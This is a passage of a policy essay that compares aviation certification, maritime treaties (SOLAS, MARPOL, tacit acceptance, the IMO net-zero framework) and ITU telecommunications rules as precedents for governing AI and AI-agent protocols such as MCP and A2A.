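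### Computers that fail differently

The FAA's older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), advises that no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. The obvious precaution is a second computer. Suppose each computer fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the target of once in a billion. But if one failure in every 1,000 has a cause that disables both computers, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

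A second identical computer protects against a broken chip but not against a bug, because both machines run the same faulty instructions. Aircraft designers therefore use dissimilar redundancy, in which the backup differs from the main system in hardware, software or both. The Airbus A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and two other computers that can take over control of pitch if both ELACs fail. The two kinds of computer originally came from different manufacturers and used different processors. Each computer has one channel that gives commands and another that checks them, and separate teams wrote the software for the two channels. Separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake, though both can still misread an unclear specification.

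Some systems use three channels, so that if a particle corrupts one, the other two outvote it (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). Daniels, a safety engineer, worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one. He guesses that L104 added a function to the A320 that the other channels did not cross-check. According to BEA's notice, the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

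An earlier Airbus incident shows the limits of having spare units. In 2008, one of the three units that supplied flight data on a Qantas A330 sent false spikes about 1.2 seconds apart. The flight-control software's rule for filtering such data could not handle that pattern, and the software pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The other two units were healthy, but the flaw was in the filtering rule. Airbus rewrote the rule, according to SIDC.

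### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

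This happened to a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and to an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

A strict numerical target does not protect against a failure that the manufacturer has put in the wrong category. In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The one-in-a-billion target therefore did not apply, and Boeing could rely on a single sensor. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor set off several alarms at once, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

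The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not learn of this. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Delegation is normal in aviation, partly because manufacturers employ most of the specialists. ICAO's manual permits it if the regulator approves and audits the procedures, but in 2014 it warned against delegating so much that manufacturers "in effect, regulate themselves".

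Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the tail moved on its own, but this warning was inadequate. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. MCAS had been part of the MAX from the start, so airlines had no safe earlier version of the software to reinstall.

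China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Australia, Singapore and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for a grounding. Canada and then the United States acted on 13 March, citing new satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The foreign regulators did not need permission from ICAO or the FAA, because Article 9 of the Chicago Convention lets a state temporarily restrict flights over its territory for public safety, provided it treats all other states' aircraft alike.

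Most states have good reason to rely on another state's certificate, because few can afford to examine an airliner's design themselves. But if the certifying state makes a mistake, every state that accepts its certificate accepts the mistake too. The state of design usually knows the most about the aircraft, but it also tends to have the most to lose from grounding it. Other states' freedom to ground the aircraft on their own was a safeguard in March 2019, but they used it too late for the people on the two flights that crashed. Grounding an aircraft after a second similar crash takes much less expertise than finding the design flaw beforehand.

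The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. EASA, which had largely relied on the FAA's work the first time, reviewed the new design itself, flew its own tests and gave its approval in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of that delay was due to safety and how much to trade.

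## How did shipping disasters become treaties?

The two best-known treaties on merchant shipping each followed a wreck. The sinking of the Titanic in 1912 led to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), and the Torrey Canyon oil spill of 1967 led to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL). Both times, governments agreed on a text much faster than they brought it into effect. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) eventually dealt with this delay by assuming that a government consented unless it objected.

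### The Titanic and the first SOLAS

The Titanic sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, and about 1,500 of them died. Within months, after a Senate inquiry, the US Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required radio operators to hold a federal licence and ships to listen constantly for distress signals, according to the Library of Congress (2024). But one country's law offered limited protection, because a ship sinking in mid-Atlantic depends on help from the nearest vessel, whichever country it is registered in.

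Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed a convention on 20 January 1914. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* lists its main requirements. Ships had to carry a radiotelegraph, and the more important classes had to keep a continuous radio watch. Inspectors had to check each ship during construction and certify it every year, and crews had to practise emergency drills. An international patrol would warn ships of icebergs. No ship could carry more people than its lifeboats and pontoon life-rafts could hold, according to a summary from the time in Maritime History of the Great Lakes. The Spectator (1914) marvelled that governments had agreed almost unanimously on such a technical subject in two months.

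Then the First World War broke out. Only five of the 13 countries ratified the convention: Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended.

Accounts differ on whether the convention entered into force. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* says it did, on 1 July 1915. According to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, the war prevented it from taking effect, although Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries applied many of its ideas in their own rules. Most likely the treaty was legally in force among a handful of states and changed little at sea. The Spectator (1929) reported that "boats for all" was on the agenda of a new conference that year. Eighteen countries attended, and the convention they wrote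 took effect in 1933, 21 years after the Titanic sank.

### The Torrey Canyon and MARPOL

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End. It was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil to Wales, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, and lost all of it.

Governments responded first with two treaties in 1969. One allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas if an accident threatens serious oil pollution, and the other covers liability for the damage. According to an IAEA document, they also amended an older oil pollution convention that year to reduce how much oil tankers could discharge when cleaning their tanks. The new limit for a voyage was one part in 15,000 of a tanker's cargo capacity, or about eight tons for a ship the size of the Torrey Canyon.

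MARPOL followed on 2 November 1973. It covered chemicals, sewage and garbage as well as oil, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force. After a series of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977, governments met again in February 1978 and wrote a protocol that absorbed the 1973 treaty, as UN Atlas of the Oceans' *MARPOL Convention* explains. The protocol gave states extra time to apply the rules on chemicals, which many had found difficult. The combined treaty entered into force on 2 October 1983, more than 16 years after the Torrey Canyon ran aground.

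Much of MARPOL concerns routine pollution. After delivering its oil, a tanker takes on seawater as ballast to stay stable. If the crew put this water in the cargo tanks, it mixes with leftover oil and pollutes the sea when they pump it out. MARPOL required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater.

### How much the wrecks contributed

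The Titanic clearly shaped the 1914 convention. The rules on lifeboats and radio watches addressed particular failures on the night of the sinking, and Lord Mersey, who had led the British inquiry, presided over the conference. But some of the work had begun before the delegates met. According to a newspaper summary in the National Library of New Zealand, the ice patrol was to continue what US ships had been doing in 1912 and 1913, along with British ice observation. The treaty turned these measures, which both governments had started after the sinking, into a shared service.

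The link between the Torrey Canyon and MARPOL is looser. States signed their first convention on oil pollution in 1954 and tightened it in 1962, so they were already addressing the problem before the wreck. The separate ballast tanks that MARPOL required would not have kept the ship off the reef. Baird Maritime's *What life was like before MARPOL* argues that the growing nuisance of tank washing did as much as spectacular accidents to bring about the treaty. The accidents of 1976 and 1977 seem to have opened the way for rules that governments had already drafted but not ratified.

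These are also two successes picked from a long history of shipwrecks. An estimate of how often a disaster produces a treaty would have to include the wrecks after which governments did nothing. If AI follows the pattern of MARPOL, a serious accident would most help rules that were already written.

### How silence became consent

States replaced SOLAS several times. The 1960 version took effect in 1965, and states adopted amendments to it in six different years between 1966 and 1973. None of these amendments entered into force through the procedure in the treaty, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Each needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of the member governments, and the number required grew as more countries joined. An amendment could fail without any opposition if ministries were busy with something else. A 1971 amendment to the old oil convention, on tankers' tanks, also did not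 enter into force, and IMO's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1971) lists it as "not yet in force".

In 1974 governments wrote a new SOLAS that included the stalled amendments and a procedure called tacit acceptance. Article VIII of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* (1974) sets out how it works for most technical rules:

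1. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, in which every party to SOLAS may vote, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.
2. IMO sends the amendment to all parties. They have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year.
3. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties object. It also fails if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume.
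4. Otherwise the parties count as having accepted it, and six months later it binds all of them except those that objected.

The committee set 1 July 2015 as the date of acceptance for one set of changes to the code on life-saving equipment (UK government, 2020). A government that ignored the changes would still be bound by them.

SOLAS has about 168 parties. Under the old procedure, an amendment would now need 112 formal acceptances, while under the new one it takes effect unless 57 parties object, or fewer if the objectors have large fleets. IMO's amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

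States kept some matters out of the fast procedure. Two-thirds of the parties must still formally accept changes to the main articles of SOLAS and to its chapter of general provisions on surveys and certificates, as the version of the treaty in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) shows. Governments were apparently willing to let a committee change lifeboat specifications without their express consent, but not their basic obligations.

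Tacit acceptance is easier to block than ICAO's similar procedure, where blocking takes a majority of all members. The tonnage test also gives extra power to states with large shipping registers, some of them small countries whose ships are mostly foreign-owned.

### Enforcing rules on another state's ships

IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Enforcement is mainly the responsibility of the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, which inspects its ships and punishes violations. But shipowners can usually choose where to register their ships. The Torrey Canyon was registered in Liberia, although it belonged to a subsidiary of a US oil company and was carrying BP's oil to Britain. Liberia's government held the inquiry into the wreck.

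A flag of convenience is a register that accepts foreign-owned ships, typically in return for fees and with few other conditions. These registers have a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose shipowners to a competitor. This makes ship safety a cooperation problem. Not all of these registers are lenient, and a country with few foreign-owned ships may also have poor inspectors.

Ports provide a second check. Under SOLAS, a port inspector normally accepts a ship's certificate as proof that the ship meets the rules, but may look further if there are "clear grounds" for believing that the ship's condition does not match the certificate. If the ship is dangerous, the port must keep it from sailing until it can do so safely, and does not need the flag state's permission. A detained ship earns nothing, so even an owner whose flag state never inspects its ships has a reason to maintain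 them.

If only one port is strict, ships might go to a neighbouring port instead. Neighbouring states can prevent this by pooling their inspections under regional agreements, so that inspectors in one country can see what those in another found. Detention records help inspectors decide which ships and flags to watch, but they are an imperfect measure of safety, since a flag's high detention rate may reflect either unsafe ships or closer inspection.

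Banks and insurers also give shipowners a reason to comply with MARPOL. A ship that does not comply would lose its certification, and without certification it cannot get insurance or bank loans, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. Shipowners therefore have a reason to comply even when their ships visit countries outside the treaty.

Port inspections work much better for some rules than for others. An inspector can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, but not what the crew pumped overboard a week earlier. In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell compared MARPOL's equipment rules with its limits on discharges and found far higher compliance with the equipment rules. Owners could save money by breaking either kind, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributed the gap to the design of the rules. This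 is unusually good evidence about a treaty's effects, because the comparison holds so much else constant. It favours rules that an outsider can check by examining the product over rules about how people use it.

IMO also audits each member state about every seven years, and a SOLAS chapter that took effect in January 2016 made these audits compulsory. Since 1997, IMO has had authority to vet how states train and certify seafarers. As in aviation, any action on a poor result is up to other states.

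### The net-zero framework

IMO has struggled to regulate greenhouse gases through these procedures. Shipping produces about 3 per cent of global emissions, and in 2023 IMO's members unanimously agreed to reach net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a plan for doing so, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The plan was an amendment to MARPOL, so it could take effect by tacit acceptance.

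The framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions. It would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel, counted from extraction to use. Both limits would tighten every year. A ship that missed only the stricter limit would pay $100 per tonne of excess emissions, and a ship that also missed the looser one would pay $380 per tonne for emissions above it. The payments would go into a fund to reward ships that used very clean fuels and to help developing countries. Ships could also buy credits from cleaner ships to cover part of their excess.

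The US government tried to stop the plan. In August 2025 four cabinet members called it "a global carbon tax on Americans" and warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). The threats included visa restrictions on seafarers, extra port fees and sanctions on officials, according to Dialogue Earth.

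Governments met in London that October to adopt the framework, but on the 17th they voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. China, India and Kenya had supported the framework in April but now supported delay. Greece and Cyprus, both major shipping countries, abstained.

The adjournment needed only a simple majority, but adopting the framework required two-thirds of the voting parties to the relevant part of MARPOL. The 49 votes against delay were 46 per cent of the votes cast for or against, so supporters were probably well short of two-thirds, although some governments that wanted more time might still have voted yes. Even after adoption, the framework could have failed, because MARPOL blocks an amendment if a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*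 reported that supporters worried that a win would not carry enough authority. Finland's representative told Dialogue Earth that US lobbying had targeted small island states and those with large ship registers.

The United States and Saudi Arabia also proposed changing the procedure so that governments would have to accept the framework explicitly, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. That part of MARPOL has 108 parties, so a two-thirds requirement would mean 72 formal acceptances, more than the 63 votes for the plan in April.

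The delay lasted longer than a year. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* reports that in spring 2026 IMO set up a working group to seek a compromise, while US officials drafted a message urging members to stop considering the framework. The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not reopen the adjourned session, so there was no vote. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would make it harder to carry out later, Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

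Members did agree on a three-page outline for a new legal text. It would replace the two limits with a single one that would split into two at an unspecified later date. It would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that companies could then earn a return after missing their targets. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027, and the adjourned session could reopen that October, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

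US pressure is one explanation for the deadlock. Another is that the framework's costs would fall very unevenly. Oil exporters would lose sales, and countries that import most of their food would pay more for it. Researchers at University College London estimated that the transport costs of global trade could rise by about 5 per cent in 2028 and by at least 20 per cent by 2035. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea asked how the fund would compensate their countries. Vanuatu's delegate, who feared for his country's survival, thought doing nothing would be much worse. A technical committee can work out how to measure a fuel's emissions, but technical expertise cannot settle who should pay.

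The same committee could still make binding rules on other subjects. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026), the committee adopted stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic in spring 2026 and took on work about autonomous ships. Ships in the new zone must burn fuel with at most 0.10 per cent sulphur. This also costs money, but coastal countries get much of the benefit in cleaner air, unlike with cuts in greenhouse gases.

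The charges also raised doubts about what tacit acceptance could be used for. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that by November 2026 several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL. States had accepted a procedure that could bind them through silence to rules on lifeboats and ballast tanks, but many were less willing to let it create a worldwide charge. An AI regime that used the same procedure would probably meet similar resistance if its rules determined which countries' firms could sell their products.

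## When does making networks work together need a treaty?

The first telecommunications treaty was a response to incompatible networks, not to a disaster. In the early 1850s, telegrams often could not cross a border by wire, because each country had built its own network with its own equipment, codes and prices. At Strasbourg, where the French network met that of the German state of Baden, a French clerk wrote out each telegram and handed it to a German colleague, who translated it and sent it on.

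Groups of neighbouring states tackled this first. Then, in May 1865, twenty states signed a single convention in Paris. They adopted Morse equipment for international lines, simplified prices and guaranteed the secrecy of telegrams. Tworek and Müller explain in *Introduction*, their overview of communications history, that national systems had grown up with different standards. The new union gave them a common set, and messages could then cross borders fairly smoothly.

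The union had less success outside technical matters. It had little authority over the private companies that owned the undersea cables, which blocked attempts to regulate their prices. States also could not agree on what people should be allowed to send, or on how to treat networks in wartime. Tworek and Müller find the same pattern later with radio and satellites, where states coordinated technical standards but did not regulate content.

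The treaty of 1865 is weaker evidence for binding AI rules than it appears. Governments ran most of Europe's telegraph networks, so an agreement between network operators was almost automatically an agreement between states. Britain, where private companies ran the telegraphs, joined only after nationalising them. Private companies run most AI systems, and they can agree on a common format without a treaty.

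### The Marconi dispute

In radio, a private company had a reason not to connect with competitors. By 1900 Guglielmo Marconi's company was the leading supplier of radio to ships. It usually leased its sets with trained operators and told the operators not to exchange messages with rival equipment, except in emergencies. A shipowner who bought a German set therefore could not use Marconi's shore stations, which were the most useful ones.

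Marconi had a reasonable commercial argument for its policy. The company had paid for the shore stations, and a rival that used them for free could sell its own sets more cheaply. But under the policy, each new Marconi ship or station made a competitor's equipment less attractive, however good it was.

The dispute soon became diplomatic. In 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a liner with German radio equipment. According to the usual account, Marconi's stations ignored the ship, so the prince could not send President Roosevelt a message of thanks. Germany invited eight other governments to Berlin in August 1903. Most backed a rule that shore stations must exchange messages with ships whatever system the ships used. Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi, did not commit themselves.

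A larger conference in Berlin in 1906 made the rule a treaty obligation, and 27 states signed. To prevent evasion, the drafters allowed a station to use a new system that couldn't communicate with others only if the nature of the technology made this unavoidable. Nobody could add a device just to block communication. The treaty also gave distress calls absolute priority. A separate agreement extended the rule to messages between ships, but Britain, Italy and several other states declined to sign it. States made the ship-to-ship rule general in London in July 1912, three months after the Titanic sank.

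Every ship gained from being able to reach every shore station, but national rivalry strongly affected who supported the rule. Germany had encouraged its radio firms to merge into a single competitor, Telefunken, in 1903, and an open network would help Telefunken sell equipment. Britain was home to the dominant firm and had less to gain. The political scientist Stephen Krasner later argued that, in telecommunications generally, power determines which of several workable rules states adopt.

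The conferences also show why a treaty was useful. German law could not compel a British company's station in Ireland to answer a German ship. Britain could have required this without a treaty, but it would have given up the company's advantage with no promise that other countries would open their stations in return.

### Four kinds of ITU rule

The telegraph union took over radio in 1932 and became ITU. Its rules now differ a good deal in legal force:

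| Rules | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | ITU's purposes, structure and powers | Treaties that bind members |
| Radio Regulations | Frequencies and satellite orbits | Treaty that binds every member |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | General principles for international services | Treaty with two versions, from 1988 and 2012 |
| Recommendations | Technical standards for networks | Voluntary unless a national law or contract makes them compulsory |

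The Radio Regulations need to bind states because a transmitter can harm people who have no dealings with its owner. If two countries put strong stations on the same frequency near a shared border, listeners on both sides may hear neither station, and neither government can prevent this just by regulating its own stations.

Network standards mostly pose a coordination problem. ITU's Recommendations include the numbering plan that gives Britain the telephone code 44 and Japan 81. A telephone company could invent its own codes, but foreign callers would then have trouble reaching its customers.

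### How a frequency gets international protection

States divide the radio spectrum at world conferences, which they hold every three or four years. The resulting table allocates each band to one or more uses, such as broadcasting, aviation or satellites. National regulators then assign particular frequencies within those bands. Many low-powered transmitters never need international attention, because their signals do not reach another country. A communications satellite usually does, and its owner's government has to take it through several steps:

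1. The government sends ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the satellite's planned orbit, frequencies and signal strength.
2. The Bureau checks and publishes the plan so that other governments can identify possible interference with their own systems.
3. The governments concerned negotiate. They might agree to reduce power, point an antenna elsewhere or use different frequencies.
4. The first government notifies the Bureau of the final assignment. If it complies with the rules, the Bureau records it in the Master International Frequency Register.
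5. The owner must start using the assignment within seven years of the original filing, or lose it.

A recorded assignment that complies with the rules has a right to international recognition, so other governments must take it into account when they later assign frequencies. The procedure largely favours whoever files first. This gives companies some certainty before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a satellite, but it also encourages governments to file for systems that may never be built. The seven-year limit is partly a response to such filings.

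When interference occurs, the affected government first contacts the government responsible for the transmitter. If they can't resolve it, ITU's Bureau can help, and the case can go to the Radio Regulations Board. The Board has twelve part-time members elected by ITU's member states. It can examine the evidence and call on a state to stop the interference, but it cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter.

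Governments have sometimes ignored their neighbours' complaints about interference for years. After a court ended Italy's state monopoly on local broadcasting in 1976, private stations multiplied, and many used frequencies that Italy had not coordinated with nearby countries. Slovenia, Croatia, Malta and others complained. Italy eventually moved or closed many television transmitters, partly by compensating their owners, but complaints about its FM radio stations continued into the 2020s. Italy did not intend the interference, but shutting down popular stations was difficult at home and the benefit went to listeners abroad.

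Deliberate interference is even harder to deal with. In 2024 the Board considered complaints from several European states that their satellites were being disrupted. The disruption appeared to come from Russian territory. The Board called on Russia to stop it, and Russia denied responsibility.

ITU's members can at least limit a state's influence by voting to keep it off the organisation's elected bodies. In 2022 Russia lost its seat on the Radio Regulations Board and the ITU Council seat that Moscow had held since 1947, and it failed to regain either in November 2026, as Leonid Konik of the Russian trade publication ComNews (2026) reported. These defeats are poor evidence that members punish interference, because the war in Ukraine gave many governments another reason to vote against Russia.

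Most governments follow the radio rules without such pressure because their own broadcasts, aircraft and satellites depend on neighbours not interfering. A state that disregards other countries' frequencies gives them a reason to do the same to it.

### The internet did without a treaty

The internet's core protocols, TCP/IP, which split data into packets and deliver them across separate networks, spread worldwide without a treaty requiring them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that anyone can join, has developed them since the 1980s. Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) attributes their success to this open process, in which participants decide by consensus and anyone can read and use the results for free. The Internet Society is the IETF's parent organisation, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the history largely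 supports that explanation.

TCP/IP beat a competitor with more official backing. In the 1980s many governments favoured Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols from the International Organization for Standardization and ITU's standards arm. From 1990 the US government required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI. TCP/IP already worked and had many users, so agencies kept using it, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

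Governments still played a large part in the internet's success. The US Defense Department paid for the early work and made every computer on its research network switch to TCP/IP in 1983. Hill, a non-government participant in ITU's treaty review, argues that the telecommunications treaty also helped, because its clause on "special arrangements" lets operators connect on terms they choose. On this view, the treaty helped mainly by allowing these arrangements.

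Voluntary adoption can also be very slow. The IETF published a new version of the internet's addressing system, IPv6, in the 1990s because the old one was running out of addresses. In the mid-2020s, much internet traffic still used the old version. A network that switched early paid for the change immediately but had to keep supporting the old version until most others had switched.

### The split in Dubai

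In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, which dated from 1988, before most people had heard of the internet. Several governments wanted the new treaty to cover internet matters. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including Russia, China and many African and Arab states. The United States, Britain and most of the European Union refused, and Converge Digest titled its report *World Conference on Telecommunications Ends without Support from Major Players*.

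LIRNEasia's *Who is responsible for the Dubai debacle* (2012) describes disagreements over a reference to human rights obligations, which China and Iran opposed, and over whether the United Nations should oversee decisions about running the internet. The Dubai conference also passed a resolution, not binding on states, that told ITU's head to help the organisation take an active role in the internet. Campaigners in Scoop's *Disaster averted, but still a lot not to like* thought this endangered the internet's openness and urged governments not to sign the treaty. LIRNEasia's writer thought talk of a calamity was overblown because the treaty would be worth so little.

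The 1988 and 2012 versions have existed side by side ever since, with little sign of serious trouble. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes a survey in which some members found no operators in their region using the treaty, and no problems from having two versions. A survey in another region found that operators do apply it, sometimes by citing it in contracts. Both sides were gathering evidence for positions they already held. But calls and data kept flowing between countries with different versions, which suggests that interoperability doesn't depend on everyone accepting the same treaty.

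Governments have nevertheless argued about a new treaty conference at every ITU plenipotentiary, the meeting that sets the organisation's direction every four years. In 2018 Arab states proposed one with African support but did not get enough backing, according to a meeting summary from ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. APNIC's *Takeaways from ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2018* (2018) reports that members agreed to keep studying the treaty and postpone the decision until after 2022. Another expert group then met six times between 2023 and 2026 but could not agree on any of the four options it listed, which ranged from suspending the discussion to calling a conference that could revise or abolish the treaty.

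Some members of the group wanted the treaty to cover new subjects, including AI, while others objected that a treaty is too inflexible for fast-changing technology. Hill proposed requiring states to prevent AI systems from having "full autonomous control" of critical parts of the international telecommunications network. His draft would also have made the builders of AI systems used in the network accountable for those systems' output.

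The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of former Soviet states, wanted a new conference and argued that unwilling countries should not be able to hold back the rest, since they could remain under the 1988 version of the treaty. Its concern about fairness is reasonable, because rich countries can negotiate technology agreements among themselves and give poorer ones no say. But a treaty without the main technology-producing countries would do little to make their systems work with everyone else's.

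### What governments decided in Doha

The next plenipotentiary took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Representatives of 179 of ITU's 194 members attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

Members agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI. They also agreed that ITU should support international AI standards and good practice that make communications more efficient and resilient, and should help developing countries acquire the skills to benefit. Gibson (2026) explains in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that these decisions shape ITU's work programmes. They do not oblige a state to regulate AI in a particular way, and any resulting ITU technical standards will normally be voluntary Recommendations.

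ITU will not be the only body setting these standards. After ITU's 2024 standards assembly, the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet governance, warned that ITU was well placed to standardise emerging technologies and might duplicate work done elsewhere. For AI, duplication would waste effort and could also produce two incompatible standards for the same task, which would defeat the purpose of having a standard.

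The treaty dispute was also on the agenda. Two days before the conference, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, which governs the treaty review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals called for new treaty negotiations or for an end to the review. ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members had resolved these proposals, and only authorised users could open the provisional Final Acts. ITU would probably have announced a new treaty conference if members had agreed to hold one, but it is unclear whether the review continues.

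### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software. An agent booking a trip may need to use a calendar, an airline's reservation system and perhaps another company's agent. Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing, so ten AI applications and twenty tools would need up to 200 connectors (10 × 20). If they all support one protocol, developers adapt each application and tool once, for a total of 30 adaptations (10 + 20).

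The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A tool's server sends the application a list of the tool's actions and the information each one requires. The AI model picks an action, the application sends the request in a standard format, and the server returns the result. OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, adopted MCP within months, as did the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu.

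Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, connects AI agents to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" describing its skills and how to contact it. Another agent can read the card, send that agent a task and receive progress reports and results, without the companies running the agents having to reveal how they work inside.

Both companies have handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google transferred A2A in June 2025. That December, Anthropic set up a new fund within the foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation, with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and transferred MCP to it. Governments have no formal vote in either project. The large AI and cloud companies have great influence because they pay for much of the work and employ many of the people who do it.

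So far these protocols have spread much as the internet's did. A developer who invents a private format mainly isolates their own product, and Anthropic's rivals evidently preferred to use its protocol rather than split the market. Making either protocol compulsory would add little, and it could lock in an immature design or expose every user to the same flaw.

Companies that control something agents need to reach are a closer parallel to Marconi's refusal. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. A common protocol cannot settle this kind of dispute, because the two companies disagree about whether to connect at all. National courts and competition authorities can often deal with it. The European Union already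 requires the largest messaging services to open themselves to competitors, and did not need a worldwide treaty to do so. A treaty would become more useful if governments began backing their own companies' refusal to deal with foreign agents, as Britain once protected Marconi's position.

Agents can also cause harm while following a protocol. MCP's specification recommends that a person be able to refuse an agent's actions, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Suppose a bug makes an AI travel agent send thousands of requests a minute to a hospital's booking system in another country. The hospital is in a similar position to a radio listener whose station is drowned out by a foreign signal, except that it can try to block the traffic. To stop the requests at their source, the hospital needs to know who operates the agent, and it needs someone in the operator's country who must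 act on its complaint.

A duty to identify the operators of agents and respond to foreign complaints is therefore a better candidate for a binding rule than the format of agents' messages. It would resemble the procedure for radio interference and share its weaknesses. Italy took decades to deal with interfering stations, even though it had no interest in keeping them as weapons. A government that wanted disruption by agents to continue could deny responsibility.

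## Do binding regimes arise only where nobody is an adversary?

The argument from aviation often comes with a historical claim that states accept binding rules for accidents and interoperability, but not for adversarial technology, which they want chiefly for the advantage it gives them over one another. If that is right, governments can write binding AI rules only while they don't see AI as a way to get ahead of their rivals.

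States have made binding treaties about weapons, and rules that first dealt with accidents now also cover hijackers and saboteurs, so the claim that binding regimes arise only where nobody is an adversary is literally false. The claim also treats accidents and interoperability as the same kind of problem, although they give states quite different reasons to keep a rule.

### Why accidents and interoperability differ

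Abbott and Snidal treat interoperability as a coordination problem and ordinary spillovers, such as pollution, as a cooperation problem. Two small tables show the difference, using illustrative numbers where higher is better.

Suppose two states must choose between rule A and rule B for ships' radios. Rule A suits State 1's manufacturers, and rule B suits State 2's. In each cell, the first number is State 1's benefit and the second is State 2's.

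| Coordination | State 2 chooses A | State 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

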